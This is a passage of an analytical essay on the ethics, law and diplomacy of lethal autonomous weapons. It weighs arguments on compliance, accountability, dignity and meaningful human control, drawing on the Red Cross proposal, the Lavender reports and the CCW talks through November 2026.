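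Tamburrini replies to Arkin that counting deaths on single battlefields leaves out the wars that would not have happened without autonomous weapons. He draws on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's argument that if fewer of a country's soldiers die, its public has less reason to oppose a war and its government has less reason to avoid one. Sharkey also worries about machines reacting to each other. In April 2011, two online booksellers' pricing programs raised prices in response to each other until a book that normally sold for $50 cost more than $23 million. Two swarms of weapons could escalate in the same way, and much faster. In 2018, Tamburrini added that hypersonic swarms might one day destroy a country's nuclear arsenal in a first strike, which would undermine deterrence.

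These forecasts are hard to test. Some of them also apply to remotely piloted drones, which already keep one side's soldiers out of danger. But Arkin's argument depends on the assumption that everything away from the battlefield stays the same, and Tamburrini is right that Arkin hasn't justified it.

### Who answers for a war crime

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus full of children. If a soldier had knowingly chosen the bus as the target, the attack would be a war crime. Tamburrini rules out blaming the weapon because it is not a moral agent. That leaves the engineers, the manufacturer's managers, the politicians who wanted the weapon, the officials who planned and made the purchase, the people who wrote the manual, the commander, and the soldiers who supervised the weapon after activation. Each contributed something, but perhaps none contributed enough to justify a charge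 of war crimes. Tamburrini calls this the "problem of many hands".

The black box makes the problem worse, because guilt usually depends on what a person knew. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. The commander can reply that he expected the weapon to attack tanks. The rules on command responsibility don't easily cover him either, since they concern crimes by subordinates and a machine can't commit a crime. The programmer finished work years earlier and, with a learned system, never wrote a rule about buses. The manufacturer delivered a product that had passed the army's tests.

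Dorigo made a similar point to Gonnelli. A soldier who presses a button at a remote console still makes a decision at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may go wrong because of an error in the algorithm or an unexpected change in the situation. Battistelli and colleagues also worry about systems that humans control only in name.

A critic can object that anyone who activates a weapon he knows to be unpredictable is already culpable. Tamburrini agrees, writing in his 2018 essay that a commander is morally and legally responsible for activating an autonomous weapon when there is a significant risk of breaking the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an accountability gap. It also becomes harder for a commander to claim that nobody could have known of the risk as Latella's warnings become better known.

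The gap doesn't close completely, though. The commander's fault would be recklessness, and international courts have differed on whether that is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's general rule requires awareness that the result will occur in the ordinary course of events. And a commander isn't reckless if he uses a thoroughly tested weapon that fails once in a hundred thousand attacks. Then there may be nobody to punish, but the same is true when the guidance of an ordinary missile fails.

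States also remain liable. Under Article 91 of the 1977 protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, which seems to include activating an autonomous weapon, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. In theory, this gives the families of the children on the bus a claim. State liability probably deters an individual officer much less than the prospect of prison. The promoters of the appeal wrote only that autonomous weapons *can* break the chain of responsibility, and these replies do not refute that.

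### Dignity and the appeal to shared humanity

The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never broke the law. Tamburrini takes one version of it, published in 2012, from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Asaro argues that every human being has a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and that a decision to kill is arbitrary unless someone makes it with reason, judgement and the capacity for compassion. A machine has no compassion and can't appreciate what a life is worth, so every killing it decides on is arbitrary. The appeal's claim about machines that decide on life and death is a short form of this argument.

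Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Tamburrini, citing a 2016 text by Heyns, presents the argument from the victim's side. The person facing the weapon cannot appeal to an opponent's humanity, so whoever leaves the decision to a machine denies that person's worth in advance. The promoters use almost the same words in their claim about victims.

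Tamburrini used the 2013 report for a different purpose in the 2018 essay. In the report, Heyns asks whether a conflict in which one side risks only money should still be called "war" rather than one-sided killing. The question is fair, but it applies equally to remotely piloted drones.

An obvious objection is that a bomb respects dignity no better than an autonomous weapon does. Nobody can plead with an artillery shell, and the crew who fired it from 20 kilometres away never saw the people it killed. Somebody decides to release an autonomous weapon over an area for an hour, just as the gunners decided to hit that place at that time and could have refused, so a defender of the argument cannot distinguish the two cases by that decision alone. Nobody considers the particular target when the autonomous weapon strikes, but the same is true of the particular people hit by a barrage against a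 square on the map.

The dignity argument works better against weapons that select human targets than against those that attack only missiles, where the relevance of dignity is hardest to see. Being killed because a machine has classified you as someone to kill may be a separate wrong, and many people find it repugnant, but it is harder to show why it is worse than dying under a barrage. Tamburrini himself reported in 2018 that critics dispute the link between dignity and the decision to kill, and that the debate was continuing.

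If Arkin's machines one day killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, anyone who rejected them for the sake of dignity would have to accept the additional deaths. Soldiers can also act out of revenge as well as compassion.

### What better technology would change

Tamburrini acknowledges that the compliance argument depends on the state of technology. If autonomous weapons came to respect the law as well as good soldiers do, this reason for a moratorium would disappear. Better technology would also narrow the accountability gap, because the users of a predictable weapon know what they are doing, but responsibility would still be spread across many people. The dignity argument doesn't depend on performance, and neither does the worry that cheap robots would encourage wars. In 2018 Tamburrini found the long-term, global consequences an especially strong reason for a ban.

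Latella's own texts rely mostly on arguments that better technology could overcome. The 2023 chapter, which he wrote with two co-authors, supplies premises for the arguments about compliance and accountability, and it limits its conclusion to the current state of the art. Latella endorsed the dignity argument in the appeal and ethical objections in the chapter, but he developed the dignity argument in neither. If learned systems became trustworthy, his objection to machine learning would no longer hold, though his warnings about hacking still would. The case for a permanent ban would then depend largely on Tamburrini's arguments.

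## Meaningful human control and the call for a ban

In 2019, Latella and the other promoters demanded a ban only on weapons without meaningful human control. In their text, published by Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, they call removing such control over targets and over life and death a moral line that nobody may cross. They want Italy to oppose these weapons at home and in diplomatic forums, and to join the states that already support a binding treaty. They don't say how much control is enough, although the scope of the ban depends on it.

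### Meaningful and nominal control

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to Article 36, a British organisation named after the article of the 1977 protocol that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. In 2013 it wrote a memorandum for the CCW delegates. In his chapter of the 2025 study by Battistelli and colleagues, Tamburrini explains that the word "meaningful" separates attentive, conscientious and thorough control from quick and superficial checks, which he calls nominal control.

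A little arithmetic (not Tamburrini's) makes the difference clearer. Suppose software proposes N targets, a fraction e of them are wrong, and the reviewers catch a fraction d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets they approve is

N · e · (1 − d)

If 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong, reviewers who catch nine of the errors let one wrong target through, while reviewers who approve everything let through all ten. Control is nominal when reviewers catch almost none of the errors (d close to zero), however many signatures the procedure requires.

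Tamburrini demands human control mostly for the same reasons he opposes the weapons, including accountability and dignity. In his 2024 article, he adds the practical reason that a person may catch errors the machine makes in the fog of war. That reason applies only if d is well above zero.

### The Red Cross's two-tier proposal

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. As Tamburrini summarises it in the study by Battistelli and colleagues, the ban would cover two kinds of weapon:

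- those whose effects nobody can predict, understand and explain, because they could strike indiscriminately
- those that people design or use to attack human beings directly, mainly because a machine alone should not decide whether someone is harmed

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. They could attack only purely military objects. Users would have to limit the duration, area and scale of the weapons' operation so that people could supervise each attack. Supervisors would also need to be able to correct the weapon or switch it off in time.

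The appeal is closer to the more moderate-sounding Red Cross proposal than it seems, because the appeal's definition already leaves out weapons under meaningful control. The Red Cross is stricter than the appeal about weapons that target people, as a comparison of four cases shows. Neither text discusses these cases, so the entries are an interpretation of both.

| Case | 2019 appeal | Red Cross proposal |
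|---|---|---|
| Missile defence with an alert crew | Probably not banned | Allowed within limits |
| Sentry gun that fires at people, with an alert operator | Possibly not banned | Banned |
| Armed robot fighter out of radio contact | Banned | Banned, or in breach of the limits on supervision |
| Software that only proposes targets | Not covered | Not covered |

Tamburrini reports that two-tier proposals now have very wide support in the CCW and the General Assembly, much wider than the earlier proposals to ban every autonomous weapon had. This is probably because governments can support them without giving up their missile defences.

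Battistelli and colleagues sort states into three groups. Israel, Russia and the United States oppose binding rules. A second group, mostly from the global South and including Argentina, Costa Rica, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan, wants a total ban. A third group, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, favours a two-tier approach.

Latella endorsed the call for a ban in 2019. Tamburrini and other contributors wrote the account of the two-tier approach in the 2025 study, so it is not evidence that Latella shares their view.

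### Iron Dome and the AI-flown fighter

Tamburrini checks real systems against the Red Cross's restrictions. Iron Dome, which Israel uses to shoot down incoming rockets, seems to satisfy them, in his view. Its operators position it, mark out the area it must protect and activate it. It then responds to rockets by itself, but the operators can switch it off at any time. The German MANTIS system has similar capabilities.

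Nobody approves each interception, so people exercise most of their control through decisions made beforehand. The off switch adds some control, but the crew has only seconds to use it. The arrangement is acceptable because the targets are rockets and the area is fixed. If the operators miss an error, the system will usually waste an interceptor, though it could also hit a friendly aircraft. The same off switch would be a much weaker safeguard on a weapon that hunts people in a town.

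His second, harder case is a 2023 test in which the US Air Force let an AI system fly a fighter in a mock dogfight against another fighter. The pilots on board could take over at any moment but never had to. The aircraft was not an autonomous weapon, because it did not select and attack targets. Tamburrini thinks present technology makes that step feasible, and asks who could supervise such an aircraft with no pilots on board.

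Supervisors at a ground station thousands of kilometres away would respond too slowly. A signal's round trip through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second, not counting processing or human reaction, and a jet flying at 300 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time. They would have to be closer, probably in another aircraft. Over enemy territory, the enemy could jam their link or shoot them down. The commander would then have to give up the mission or let the fighter continue alone. Tamburrini doubts that letting it continue is compatible with the Red Cross's restrictions, especially if later versions also bomb targets on the ground. He notes that the Red Cross repeated its proposal almost word for word in 2024, after the tests.

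This shows that the restrictions would be a military disadvantage, not that they are unworkable. A treaty could require the aircraft to break off when it loses contact. Armies would dislike such a rule, since the enemy could drive the aircraft away by jamming it. A dogfight over the open sea, with only military aircraft around, endangers civilians much less than a bombing raid, so the case for human intervention at every moment is weaker there, at least if the concern is distinction. But if the other fighter has a pilot, the ban on attacking people directly becomes relevant. Tamburrini doesn't discuss whether shooting down a crewed aircraft counts as attacking an object or a person.

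### Lavender and the extension to decision-support systems

According to an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli army used three systems, Lavender, Habsora and Where's Daddy?, to draw up lists of potential targets in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and a team of specialists had to approve or reject each proposed target. The Israeli army has said that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

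The journalists' anonymous sources described control that was closer to nominal. Tamburrini reports, in the study by Battistelli and colleagues, that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. One source compared the work to a factory, said there was no time to examine a target in depth, and felt that superiors judged the staff by the number of targets they produced. Tests had found that up to 10% of the identifications were wrong. Tamburrini treats these details as one case, although the output figures and the factory remark come from reporting on Habsora, which mostly proposed buildings, and the error rate concerns Lavender, which marked people.

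An army could carefully review a hundred targets a day if it hired enough analysts and let them reject targets. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day would have two hours for each target. Tamburrini thinks the pressure on reviewers came from the search for speed. Careful reviewers are slower than the software, so proposals pile up, and superiors who want to attack faster than the enemy can react see the reviewers as the bottleneck.

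He then draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why people under this pressure tend to agree with the machine. They rely on fast intuition when they have no time for slow analysis. They focus on the information in front of them, neglect what is missing, and stay close to the first answer they receive, even if it is wrong. Tripeni (2025) examines the same danger, called automation bias, in *Cmd/Ctrl. Considerazioni etiche e operative sull'uso di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale*. These general findings about human judgement and a few anonymous testimonies are not enough to establish how many bad targets the Israeli reviewers approved.

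Tamburrini concludes that putting a person between the software and the attack is not enough, and that the demand for meaningful control must extend to decision-support systems. In the 2024 article, he holds commanders responsible for giving reviewers the conditions they need, starting with enough time.

The 2023 chapter is less strict on this point. Latella and colleagues accept machine learning as an aid, provided that it isn't the only basis for a critical decision. The Lavender reports suggest how an army could appear to follow that rule while breaking it. If the analyst checks nothing, the software's output is the only basis for the decision, no matter who signs it. The rule therefore needs a condition about time and independent information, which Tamburrini, who co-wrote the chapter, supplied in his later work.

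The extension makes a treaty harder to design. An inspector could at least ask how an autonomous weapon behaves after activation, but would find little evidence of whether an officer had really thought about a target. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, and some governments might even find it convenient to keep a person in the loop only as a formality.

### Three objections to a treaty

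The United States and Russia maintain that existing humanitarian law is enough. Their position has some merit, since attacking civilians is illegal whatever the weapon, and the parties to the 1977 protocol must already review new weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2018) examined an older version of this claim by the jurist Christopher Greenwood, who thought the priority was to apply existing rules rather than write new ones. Fabrizio Battistelli, the president of Archivio Disarmo, answered the two governments at the Senate meeting in January 2026. According to Archivio Disarmo, he said that the principles of humanitarian law are necessary but too general to be sufficient, so states need to agree on specific rules.

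His reply is persuasive for at least some rules. Lawyers can argue for years about whether civilian harm was "excessive", but a ban on weapons that target people would let them reject a weapon before anyone used it. National reviews are mostly secret and depend on tests that may not predict how a learned system will behave in war. But a specific rule may also exclude a weapon that would have caused less harm than the alternatives, as Arkin worries.

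A second complaint is that "control" is too vague. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's directive, which is hardly more precise. The Red Cross's limits on targets, time and area make the demand more concrete, though words such as "effective" and "timely" remain open to dispute. For decision-support systems, measuring d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, could be part of the answer. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into their X-ray screens to see whether the staff notice them. An army could similarly put known false targets into the lists, with safeguards against anyone attacking them, and count how many its reviewers catch. However, it would have little reason to show the result to other countries.

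Some also fear that rivals will not comply with a ban. Haski (2026), in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità*, cites a head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who said that if adversaries have these weapons, the United States will need them too. Haski counts the bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines as successes, but notes that cluster munitions have returned to the battlefield in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined the treaty against them. States can also leave a treaty when a threat grows. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because of Russia.

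The most serious of the three objections is that autonomy is harder to verify than any of these weapons, since a software update can add it to an existing drone. Supporters of the mine treaty reply that it made mines disreputable even among states that did not join, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might do the same without reliable inspections. Such a treaty would probably work better against open sales and official doctrine than against a secret wartime update.

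### The talks up to November 2026

On 2 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution doesn't bind states, and it called for consultations in New York in 2025 rather than treaty negotiations. Resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December, dealt with military AI more broadly. Tamburrini cites it as a sign that the debate should cover more than autonomous weapons.

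The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. At its Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the parties considered whether to open treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Mexico, which the 2025 study lists among the supporters of a total ban, had thus joined governments that would accept limits.

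The conference ended on 21 November without a ban or a commitment to negotiate one. The parties agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. Cavalli (2026), in *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*, reports that the mandate includes the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. Haski thinks China was just as reluctant to accept constraints but could protect its image in the global South by leaving the veto to Russia and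 the United States.

The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, presented the outcome as a success. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), he said that the 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Both descriptions fit the mandate, which gives the parties a task and a date after more than ten years of discussion but does not oblige them to produce law.

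Chronicle.lu reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the consensus framework. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both came about this way, outside the CCW. Around 100 willing governments could probably agree on a text much sooner if opponents were not part of the negotiations. But the treaty would bind few of the states most likely to build the weapons, at least at first.

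### Italy's position

Italy has moved towards the position of the appeal's promoters. In 2018 its government considered a ban premature and existing law sufficient. According to a provisional Stop Killer Robots count reported by Cavalli, Italy was among the countries in Geneva in 2026 that wanted to negotiate a binding instrument within a year, though it remained open to mixed solutions. Italy's position still falls short of the ban the promoters wanted, and their appeal may not have caused the change.

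Italy's domestic position is less clear. On 10 September 2026 the government introduced a Senate bill on national defence, whose fifth article regulates uncrewed military systems. The parliamentary research service describes aircraft under "remote or autonomous" control, and ships that remain under a naval officer's authority even when they steer themselves. Cavalli contrasts this with the government's stance in Geneva, but somewhat overstates the contrast, because a ship that steers itself does not necessarily choose its own targets. Still, the bill doesn't rule out autonomous weapons, and both Italy's 2025 law on AI and the European Union's AI Act exempt military uses.

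Three opposition senators from Alleanza Verdi e Sinistra, including Tino Magni, who hosted the January meeting in the Senate, have proposed amendments to the bill. The amendments would exclude weapons that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and require a two-thirds majority in the parliamentary committees for every new procurement programme. In early December 2026, the bill was still at its first reading.
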